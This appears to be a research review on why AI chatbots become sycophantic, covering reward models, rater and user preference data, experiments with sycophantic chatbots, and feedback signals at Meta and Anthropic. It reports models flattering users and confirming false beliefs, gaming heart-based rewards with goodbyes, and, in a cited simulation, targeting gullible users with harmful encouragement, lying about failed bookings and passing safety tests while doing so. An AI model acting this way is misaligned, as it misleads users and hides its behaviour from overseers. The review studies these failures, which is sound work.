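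Reward models could favor agreement too much because many users are right, and raters reasonably reward replies that agree with those users. A reward model might learn that agreement is good in general and also reward replies that agree with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to correct the excess by removing the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded most closely to agreement with the user. Consistent with this account, they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

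*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) produced such a shortcut on purpose by altering part of a preference dataset so that a sycophantic phrase became a strong but unreliable clue to the better reply. A standard reward model trained on this data became vulnerable to flattering but wrong replies. This confirms that the mechanism can work, but not that it is common in ordinary rating data.

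A preference for confident answers may produce a similar error. Fein and colleagues' reward models picked the correct answer 22.6% less often on average when it began with an expression of uncertainty. A cautious correction could therefore score lower than a confident endorsement of the user's mistake, even if the reward model did not particularly favor agreement.

### AI judges and their instructions

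The excess that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges matters because such judges now supply much of the preference data for some models, including OLMo 3. Instructing judges against sycophancy may not stop them from favoring it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma choose between replies guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model they fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. They also fitted a version that could not reward any behavior their criteria listed as undesirable.

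Instructions that never mention sycophancy can encourage it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the judge should reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each set of criteria, the researchers then trained a small Llama model against a judge that used those criteria, and another against a judge that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and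 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how a developer could introduce sycophancy by accident, but not how often this happens.

### Whether raters and users want different things

When two replies differed in agreeableness, paid raters in HH-RLHF and users in Chatbot Arena both preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. At first sight, this suggests that the two groups have similar tastes.

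The similarity disappears on some subjects. When a user made an unfounded moral claim or misjudged a conflict with someone, Arena's visitors favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. On high-stakes claims of all kinds, the figures were 16.3 and 2.9 points. People with a real quarrel or decision may want support more than people paid to imagine being in their place do. That would fit the user-demand explanation, but the difference could also be an effect of judging one's own conversation, which would appear in any group of users.

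The comparison is inconclusive because the two groups saw different questions and replies. Chatbot Arena also has more users who seem closed to criticism. Its users may not resemble the customers of any particular chatbot, since they went to the site to compare models.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) puts paid raters closer to the position of users. Kirk and colleagues, who trained their models on these ratings, describe how participants wrote their own opening messages, rated up to four replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The crowdworkers include samples representative of the British and American populations, and the dataset links every rating to a profile of the rater. About two-thirds of the advice requests that Cheng and colleagues analyzed came from PRISM, so the preference for emotional validation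 isn't limited to people judging a stranger's problem.

PRISM's profiles also record how familiar participants were with language models and how they used them, so researchers could check whether frequent users reward sycophancy more than people who rarely use chatbots. But that comparison wouldn't show what attracts people to a particular product.

Community Alignment has more overlap among its raters. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. This overlap lets researchers separate differences between people from differences between prompts. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but the preference for agreement was just as weak in the English part, so language doesn't explain it.

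How the replies were generated may explain more. The dataset's creators deliberately varied them, because a model's usual replies are too alike to reveal people's different values. Participants may have chosen based on those values rather than on whether a reply agreed with them.

Even in this dataset, the overall figure combines opposite tendencies. American participants favored the more agreeable reply by 10.1 percentage points when a user made a false factual claim, but favored the less agreeable reply by 14.2 points when the user made a debatable claim about their own character or abilities. Each result is based on only about 100 choices, but together they suggest that a group can dislike flattery and still reward agreement with factual errors.

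None of these datasets includes judgments of the same replies from both paid raters and a product's own users. A preference among raters for replies that agree with the user could therefore be specific to their situation or a common human taste that users share.

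## Experiments on whether people want sycophantic chatbots

Researchers can test whether people like sycophancy when discussing their own problems by recruiting participants and randomly assigning each one to a more or less sycophantic chatbot. Because participants don't choose their chatbot, self-selection into a product can't explain a difference in ratings. A clear preference for the more sycophantic chatbots would be evidence that people commonly like sycophancy, but not that a product's own users like it more than other people do.

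### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where users had blamed the poster. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat.

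In the live chats, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning to it 13% higher, differences of about 0.5 and 0.6 points on seven-point scales. In the imagined disputes, they rated the quality of its replies 15% higher. Participants liked the sycophantic chatbot more even though it left them more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

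According to the study's 2025 preprint, however, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have been reacting to the condemnation as much as to the flattery. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Even the disapproving chatbot was rated fairly well. The sycophantic chatbot's average quality rating was 0.46 points, or 9%, higher, which implies that the disapproving one averaged about 5 out of 7.

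One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied the tone of the replies. A warm, humanlike style did not by itself significantly raise ratings of quality or the intention to return. This suggests that participants cared more about the verdict on their behavior than about how it was delivered. By contrast, the rating data that Cheng and colleagues analyzed showed a preference for gentle language but no extra preference for replies that accepted the user's framing. But two ordinary replies to the same question rarely differ as much as a full endorsement and a moral rebuke.

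Participants may also have taken agreement for accuracy. They described the chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often whether it took their side or not. Even people who care only about the truth would reward agreement if they expected to be right, because they would have a reason to trust an adviser who agreed. For example, someone might think there is a 70% chance they were in the right, and an even chance that the chatbot is a good judge, correct 80% of the time, rather than a poor one, correct half the time. If the chatbot agrees, their estimate of the chance that it is a good judge should rise from 50% to 55%. If it disagrees, their estimate should fall to 43%.

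### A choice among three chatbots

The reasons people gave in another experiment suggest that they want more than accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 Americans describe a personal situation and briefly discuss it with each of three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned the user's reasoning.

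When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The topic and the order of the conversations made no detectable difference. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging version to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often described it as objective.

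This preference doesn't match what people say beforehand they want from AI. In a separate experiment, 228 people rated the importance of different kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from a chatbot. They valued understanding and validation much more from people than from AI, but practical advice about equally from both. When 391 others discussed a problem with a chatbot, the sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one for understanding and validation, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations respectively, but had no detectable advantage in practical advice.

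People might therefore come to a chatbot for information and then return because it makes them feel understood. If so, sycophancy could help a product keep users even if it did little to attract them. But the averages can't rule out a smaller group who come for validation from the start, and people may not admit to wanting it from a machine.

The alternatives in this experiment were also less agreeable than most commercial chatbots. To make the neutral version, Ibrahim and colleagues had the model draft a reply and then remove any validating language from it. The 54.6% figure therefore comes from comparing the sycophantic chatbot with unusually neutral or critical ones, not with the products people already use.

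### Experiments with an ordinary chatbot

Hall and Hart added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison in a 2026 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one, or a popular model with its default behavior.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their own thoughts further. The default chatbot was similar to the validating one in how appealing people found it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how much thought they put into it.

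Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's desire for approval makes AI agreeable. Their experiment supports the idea that people desire approval, since participants enjoyed it and found the default chatbot about as appealing as one designed to give it. The experiment can't show whether users or training made the default chatbot agreeable, because participants would have enjoyed it just as much in either case.

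Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used subjects less personal than relationships. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They gave the ordinary version no special instructions about its manner. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic versions to support the user, one mildly and one strongly.

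The researchers also tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four scored about the same on a separate test of general knowledge.

Participants nevertheless liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points below the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, after adjustment for other differences. Neither sycophantic version scored detectably higher than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

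The lower ratings could reflect a dislike of disagreement or of how the objective version expressed it, because the instructions changed both. Higher ratings did not come with longer conversations. People exchanged about 3.6 messages and replies per topic with the objective version and 3.3 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants were not knowingly choosing false answers.

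### Extra sycophancy in economic decisions

The main evidence that people do not want ever more sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults to match the national population by gender, race and age, although the sample was somewhat younger and better educated. Each person made ten of 30 decisions in economics and related fields, which included estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

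In one task, for example, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles on the way but has a 10% chance of getting lost. The participant first says whether they lean towards sending a little or a lot. They then either decide alone or discuss the choice for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot has instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one also has instructions to help the participant feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

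The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Each version ran on GPT-4o in some conversations and the newer GPT-5.2 in others, so the experiment could compare the appeal of extra sycophancy with that of a newer model.

| Participants' response | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
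|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

Extra sycophancy slightly lowered all three measures, although the evidence for a fall in demand is weak (p < 0.10). For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of their answers on the last measure determined which chatbot they met in a later conversation. Participants clearly preferred the newer model, so they could tell the chatbots apart well enough to express a preference.

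The effects on decisions may help explain the ratings. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot left the two groups about as far apart as they would have been without AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that even the ordinary chatbot would push the groups further apart.

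Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, although it left them even more certain of their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that an agreeable chatbot can still mention things the user has overlooked, but that a more sycophantic one does this less, which would make the conversation less useful.

As a limited form of self-selection, participants in the experiment also said, before most decisions, whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with AI. They wanted help more often with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They did not favor the tasks in which AI pushed people further towards their initial leaning. This is evidence about what people use a chatbot for, not which chatbot they choose.

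### Why the results differ

The experiments compared sycophantic chatbots with quite different alternatives.

| Study | Topic | Alternative to the sycophantic chatbot | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Personal conflicts | Disapproving | Ratings | Sycophantic preferred |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Neutral or challenging | Choice | Sycophantic preferred |
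| Hall and Hart | Relationships | Challenging | Ratings | Sycophantic preferred |
| Hall and Hart | Relationships | Ordinary | Ratings | About equal |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Objective | Ratings | Sycophantic preferred |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Ordinary | Ratings | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social decisions | Ordinary | Ratings and incentivized choice | Ordinary slightly preferred |

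The studies disagree mostly because they compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. People preferred a sycophantic chatbot to one that was neutral, challenging or disapproving, but none of the three experiments that used an ordinary chatbot as the comparison found a clear gain from making it more sycophantic. The live chats in the *Science* study also fit this pattern. Their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiment in effect compared a normal level of endorsement with condemnation.

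The topic of conversation could still matter. In many of the economic tasks, a bad decision cost participants money, which gave them a reason to value information over reassurance. Conlon and Schwardmann note that extra sycophancy might have stronger effects when a decision involves someone's identity or ego. But Hall and Hart's default and validating chatbots received similar ratings, which suggests that people want little extra validation even when discussing relationship problems. No experiment has added the same amount of sycophancy to an ordinary chatbot in both personal and economic conversations.

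The type of measure probably explains less, because ratings and incentivized choices pointed in the same direction in the economic experiment. But the incentive was small, since few participants' choices took effect and each affected only one short conversation.

### Whether current models are near the level people like best

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. To see what their data imply, let s be a chatbot's level of sycophancy and s* the level people like best. Suppose ratings fall equally fast on either side of it:

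rating = highest rating − c × (s − s*)².

Here c is a positive number that measures how quickly ratings fall. If people prefer the less sycophantic of two chatbots, s* must lie below the midpoint between them. Measured by the share of supporting considerations, the two chatbots scored 62% and 77%, so people's favorite level is below about 70%. It could be 62%, where the ordinary chatbot already is, or 50%, where a chatbot would raise both sides equally.

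The economic experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so it can't rule out that the ordinary one is already too agreeable. In the policy discussions, the objective version's low ratings suggest that people don't want a large reduction in sycophancy. They might still accept a small one, and the objective version also differed in manner, which may have affected its ratings.

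If ordinary chatbots are already at users' favorite level of sycophancy, the formula implies that small reductions would barely lower satisfaction. If moving all the way from the ordinary version to the objective one lowers satisfaction by 0.64 points, moving a quarter of the way would lower it by one-sixteenth as much, or 0.04 points. A developer could then hardly cite strong demand from the average user as the reason for keeping sycophancy at its current level.

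The level of validation that users rate highest on average can also hide large differences between them. Half might want much more validation and half much less, and the average rating could still peak at the current level.

Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their chatbots with 54 other models from eight companies. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, and counted the considerations in its first reply. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

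The earliest models scored somewhat lower than later ones, but scores have shown no clear trend since 2024. The small upward slope could be chance. If it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. This is evidence against a strong industry-wide feedback loop between chatbots and their users. It doesn't rule out such a loop at one company, or one that developers have held back by penalizing sycophancy.

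The comparison also covers only one kind of sycophancy, so a model that gave balanced advice about a tax bill might still flatter someone who described a quarrel. About a quarter of the replies raised no consideration on either side, and the researchers scored these as balanced, which could make differences between models harder to see.

All 54 models were sycophantic, which suggests causes that companies share. These could include a common human taste for sycophancy, similar training methods, or training on one another's outputs. One product's audience can't easily explain a tendency found across the industry, although it could explain why that product is more sycophantic than another.

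Users' tastes could also match chatbots' behavior because people have grown used to the chatbots they have. Someone who has spent two years with an agreeable assistant might find a balanced one cold, even if they would have liked it before.

### Who likes sycophancy more

When choosing among three chatbots, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or challenging version. This could mean that tastes differ widely, but each person chose only once, so the choice may instead reflect which conversation happened to go better. If the same people made the same choice again on a different topic, that would be evidence of stable tastes.

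The *Science* study tested whether personality, demographics and experience with AI changed how much people preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Agreeableness, gender and AI use were related to how people rated replies overall, but none of the factors significantly changed the preference for sycophantic ones. The average preference was therefore not confined to an obvious group such as heavy users.

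The experiments could still have missed differences large enough to matter. In the live chats, sycophancy raised the intention to return by 0.61 points, with a margin of error of about 0.28. If the researchers compared the more frequent half of AI users with the less frequent half, the margin of error for the difference would be about twice as large, or 0.55 points. If sycophancy raised the intention to return by 0.85 points among frequent users and 0.35 among infrequent users, the experiment would probably not have detected the gap. A gap of that size could be important because training can turn a small difference in preferences into a large difference in behavior.

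Ibrahim and colleagues found similar null results, though mostly for the effects of sycophancy rather than the choice of chatbot. How often people used AI did not change how much support they felt they received from the sycophantic version. In a three-week experiment, the effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI. A weak network is only a rough sign of loneliness, because people with many friends can still feel lonely. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report whether the choices of the 500 people who picked among the three versions differed by any of these traits.

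In the economic experiment, people who used AI at least weekly found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than other people did. They seem to like talking to chatbots more in general, which could explain their heavier use even if they don't like flattery more than others do.

These frequent users also moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so they were not more easily confirmed in their existing views. However, this result measures influence and doesn't show whether they liked flattery, since people can enjoy flattery without acting on it or be swayed by it even if they dislike it.

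The evidence on influence is mixed. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, sycophantic replies more strongly persuaded people with more positive attitudes to AI that they were in the right. The two findings don't directly conflict, because enthusiasm for AI is different from frequent use, and a moral dispute is different from an economic decision.

*Reflecting the Self* examined narcissism, a possible reason to want a flattering machine, in older adults who evaluated either an empathic or a cold robot. People who scored higher on narcissistic admiration, the self-promoting side of the trait, felt more recognized by the robot and rated it better, and this relationship did not reliably differ between the two robots. Those who scored higher on narcissistic rivalry, the more hostile side, felt less recognized, mainly by the empathic robot. Warmth is different from agreement with the user,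 but the results give little support to the idea that narcissistic people simply prefer the machine that treats them most warmly.

### What short sessions with paid participants miss

The paid participants in these experiments may closely resemble the people who rate chatbots, which would make the experiments less useful for telling users' tastes from raters' tastes. The *Science* study, Ibrahim and colleagues, Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann all recruited through Prolific, which also supplied raters for PRISM and for the comparisons by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Participants who discuss their own problems are in a user's position, but they still signed up for paid online studies. A preference found among them could enter a chatbot through paid ratings as easily as through user feedback.

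The researchers also chose the occasion for each conversation. In the live chats about past conflicts, 881 of the 1,713 people who started the survey did not continue, because they had no experience very similar to one of four examples. The researchers chose fairly minor and ambiguous disputes to avoid distressing people. Users of a real product decide when to ask for advice, and some ask during a crisis, when they may want more comfort or need more criticism.

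Most sessions ended before anyone could learn whether the advice was good. A person who feels understood today may be annoyed next week if the chatbot's encouragement leads to a confrontation that goes badly. Ratings at the end of a chat measure only the first reaction, and people who say they intend to return may not do so.

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some idea of whether the appeal of sycophancy wears off. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical support could be harmful.

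People consistently felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and found it more helpful. The feeling of being understood grew over time with both versions, but faster with the sycophantic one, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group also became more willing to seek advice from their chatbot relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Repeated use may therefore strengthen people's preference for sycophancy.

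Despite this growing appeal, dropout did not differ significantly among the three versions, and about 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so those who disliked their chatbot had a reason to continue. Users of a real product can switch to another chatbot or stop.

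## What users' own feedback rewards

Chatbot users can rate replies, ignore them or leave, and companies record what they do. Because these people chose to use the product, their behavior could show more directly than experiments with paid participants whether users reward sycophancy. But a rating doesn't show why the user gave it, and most replies get no rating.

### The signals and the people behind them

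Some user feedback is deliberate, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart or a written comment to the company. Other feedback is inferred from behavior, such as whether the user replies within ten minutes, asks for a different answer or comes back the next day. Users also react in the conversation, with messages like "Great job!" or "That's wrong."

Users rarely give deliberate feedback such as hearts. Han and colleagues still trained on hearts, partly because they are associated with loyalty. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Similar increases in thumbs up and thumbs down were associated with 5% higher and 7% lower odds, respectively. These comparisons adjust for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already liked it might both send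 hearts and return, so the figures don't show that replies worth a heart bring people back.

A company can collect reactions only from people who choose to use its chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' online discussions, describes some people who noticed the chatbot's sycophancy, stopped conversing with it, and kept using it only for practical tasks. They are still users, but their dislike of flattery no longer shows up in feedback on personal conversations. The discussions can't show how common this is.

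Users then select which replies to rate. Companies often summarize thumbs by the positivity rate, the share of clicks that are thumbs up:

positivity rate = s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × d).

Here s is the share of users who are satisfied, u is the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs up, and d is the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs down. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with both practical and emotional conversations, and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 1% of the time after either kind. If satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time after practical conversations but 2% of the time after emotional ones, the positivity rates are 80% and 89%. The company would see an apparent preference for emotional conversations, although users were equally satisfied with both.

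### Thumbs on conversations that could weaken judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used ratings of Anthropic's Claude to examine whether users approve of conversations that could weaken their judgment. They divide this risk, which they call disempowerment potential, into three kinds. Claude might confirm a false belief (reality distortion), judge who is right or wrong so that the user doesn't have to (value judgment distortion), or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged (action distortion).

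These categories only partly overlap with sycophancy. Anthropic says sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism behind potential reality distortion. In severe cases, Claude answered users' claims of persecution or cosmic importance with words such as "CONFIRMED". But a chatbot that writes a breakup message on request is obliging the user rather than flattering them.

Severe cases were rare. Claude Opus 4.5 graded about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300, for value judgment distortion in 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion in 1 in 6,000. The combined risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

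For the ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these interactions a thumbs up. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three kinds. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people who discuss relationships click thumbs up more often than programmers do.

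The share of thumbs up fell well below average when users seemed to realize they had adopted values or taken actions that weren't their own. This is partly true by definition, because the grader identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret or resentment. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

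The ratings are weak evidence about any particular reply. The researchers graded the whole conversation up to the rated message, so a user might click thumbs up for a well-written email ten messages after Claude endorsed a doubtful suspicion. They would then count that click as approval of a conversation with disempowerment potential. The data also contain no alternative replies, so they can't show whether someone who asked "Am I wrong?" and got a firm verdict would have liked a more careful answer just as much.

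Timing may also explain part of the difference. The positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. If all the interactions with disempowerment potential had come from June 2025 or later, timing alone would give them a positivity rate of about 83%, three points above the baseline.

Another of the paper's comparisons has the same problem. Over about 14 months, the correlation between a subject's share of rated interactions and its rate of disempowerment potential was 0.92 for mental health, 0.83 for personal relationships and −0.92 for software development. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same months will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. People may be returning to subjects where Claude validates them, but these correlations aren't enough to show it.

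The increase in disempowerment potential may reflect changes in who gives feedback and which conversations they rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users report fewer failures, so emotional conversations make up more of what they rate. Users may also have become more willing to say they are struggling, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. A company could therefore see growing approval of validation in its feedback even if users' preferences had not changed.

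### A reward model on the same kind of conversation

The researchers also compared replies to the same prompts, using a reward model in place of users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those picked changed little as the samples grew.

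The reward model showed no strong preference of the kind the thumbs ratings suggest. The pattern in the ratings may come from differences between users and conversations, which disappear when the question stays the same, or the reward model may not reflect users' tastes. The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which could hide a modest preference. In any case, training with this reward model would probably not have removed the behavior on such prompts.

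### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues measured the effect of rewarding predicted hearts by randomly assigning users to versions of the model trained with different weights on that reward. Each version received at least a million prompts. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version trained without the reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

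The absolute change was small, from about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%, and it should probably be wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many. The larger gain is well beyond what chance would explain.

The average helpfulness score, measured by a separate reward model, fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the stronger one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the stronger one. The stronger version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

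The model had learned this from how people use hearts. Users often send one to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model also treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although in nearly all cases the user simply hadn't reacted. It sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, which rarely earn hearts, and was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias against refusals.

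### Why thumbs were unsuitable as a direct reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, describes similar problems in a product built for entertainment and companionship. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether users would continue the conversation, send a heart, click thumbs up or down, or write a comment.

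These classifiers learned users' clicking habits. Users often gave a thumbs up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the classifiers favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy ChatGPT showed after OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward.

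Other errors came from the context around the reply. The share of positive ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could predict the rating by recognizing the use. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages. A model trained to maximize the classifier's score might learn little about how to improve its next reply.

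Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. They instead used two of them, continued conversation and thumbs up, to help rank candidate replies, and trained the model on the best ones. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging.

Annotators' judgments did not prevent overoptimization. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, the number of people using the product hardly changed, and their use of it fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such rates from the reward model below 65%.

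User demand remained a goal after thumbs were dropped as a direct reward. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with the amount of use rising by up to 19.4%. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the preachy share fell from about 25% to under 18%. Nie and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so these changes may or may not have included more agreement. In a small study, predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation ranked the versions in much the same order as the annotators' reward model did. This is consistent with users and annotators having similar tastes, though the annotators were also told to look for engaging replies.

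A chatbot can also pick up a habit from user conversations without being rewarded for it. The team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the training prompts. If flattery spreads in the same way, a company that reuses its chatbot's conversations as prompts could reinforce flattery even if no rater or user rewarded it.

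### Clicking habits and actual wants

Goodbyes may get more hearts because users who are about to leave are thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, not because they want it to say goodbye. Rewarding those farewells teaches the model to say goodbye more often, even in unfinished conversations, where users don't want it to.

Replies containing "bye" probably explain little of Meta's 28% gain. They increased by about two percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as an average reply to earn a heart, they would have added only about 2% to the total. Other sign-offs may have added more. But the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may well want warmth.

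Hearts alone don't show how much of that gain reflects a real preference. If users prefer the warmer tone, they should also choose that version over the other or return to it more often, whereas a habit of clicking hearts would raise only the number of hearts. The published gains are in hearts, not in return visits or choices between versions.

This distinction affects what user feedback can show about the cause of sycophancy. A random sample of adults might also thank a chatbot at the end of a conversation and ignore its clarifying questions. If a model learned sycophancy from these habits, the sycophancy would be a training artifact, even though the data came from the product's own users.

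### Different treatment for a susceptible minority

What a few users reward might change only how the model treats those users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. The text given to the chatbot described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent.

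Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated into giving positive feedback, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no substantial increase after training on user feedback. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

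Feedback in these simulations could also reward behavior that users did not want. When a ticket booking failed, users who couldn't see the error gave better ratings if the chatbot said the booking had succeeded, so the model learned to lie about bookings.

The two types of people in the earlier worked example show why targeting matters for self-selection. Type A people prefer the agreeable reply 70% of the time, and type B people prefer it 45% of the time. The starting model agrees 20% of the time, and β is 0.1. If the model can tell the types apart, the formula applies to each type separately; otherwise, the model learns from their combined preference.

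| Mix of types A and B | Agreement if the model can't tell them apart | With type A if it can | With type B if it can | Average if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/98 | 4% | over 99% | 3% | 5% |
| 30/70 | 40% | over 99% | 3% | 32% |
| 60/40 | 94% | over 99% | 3% | 61% |

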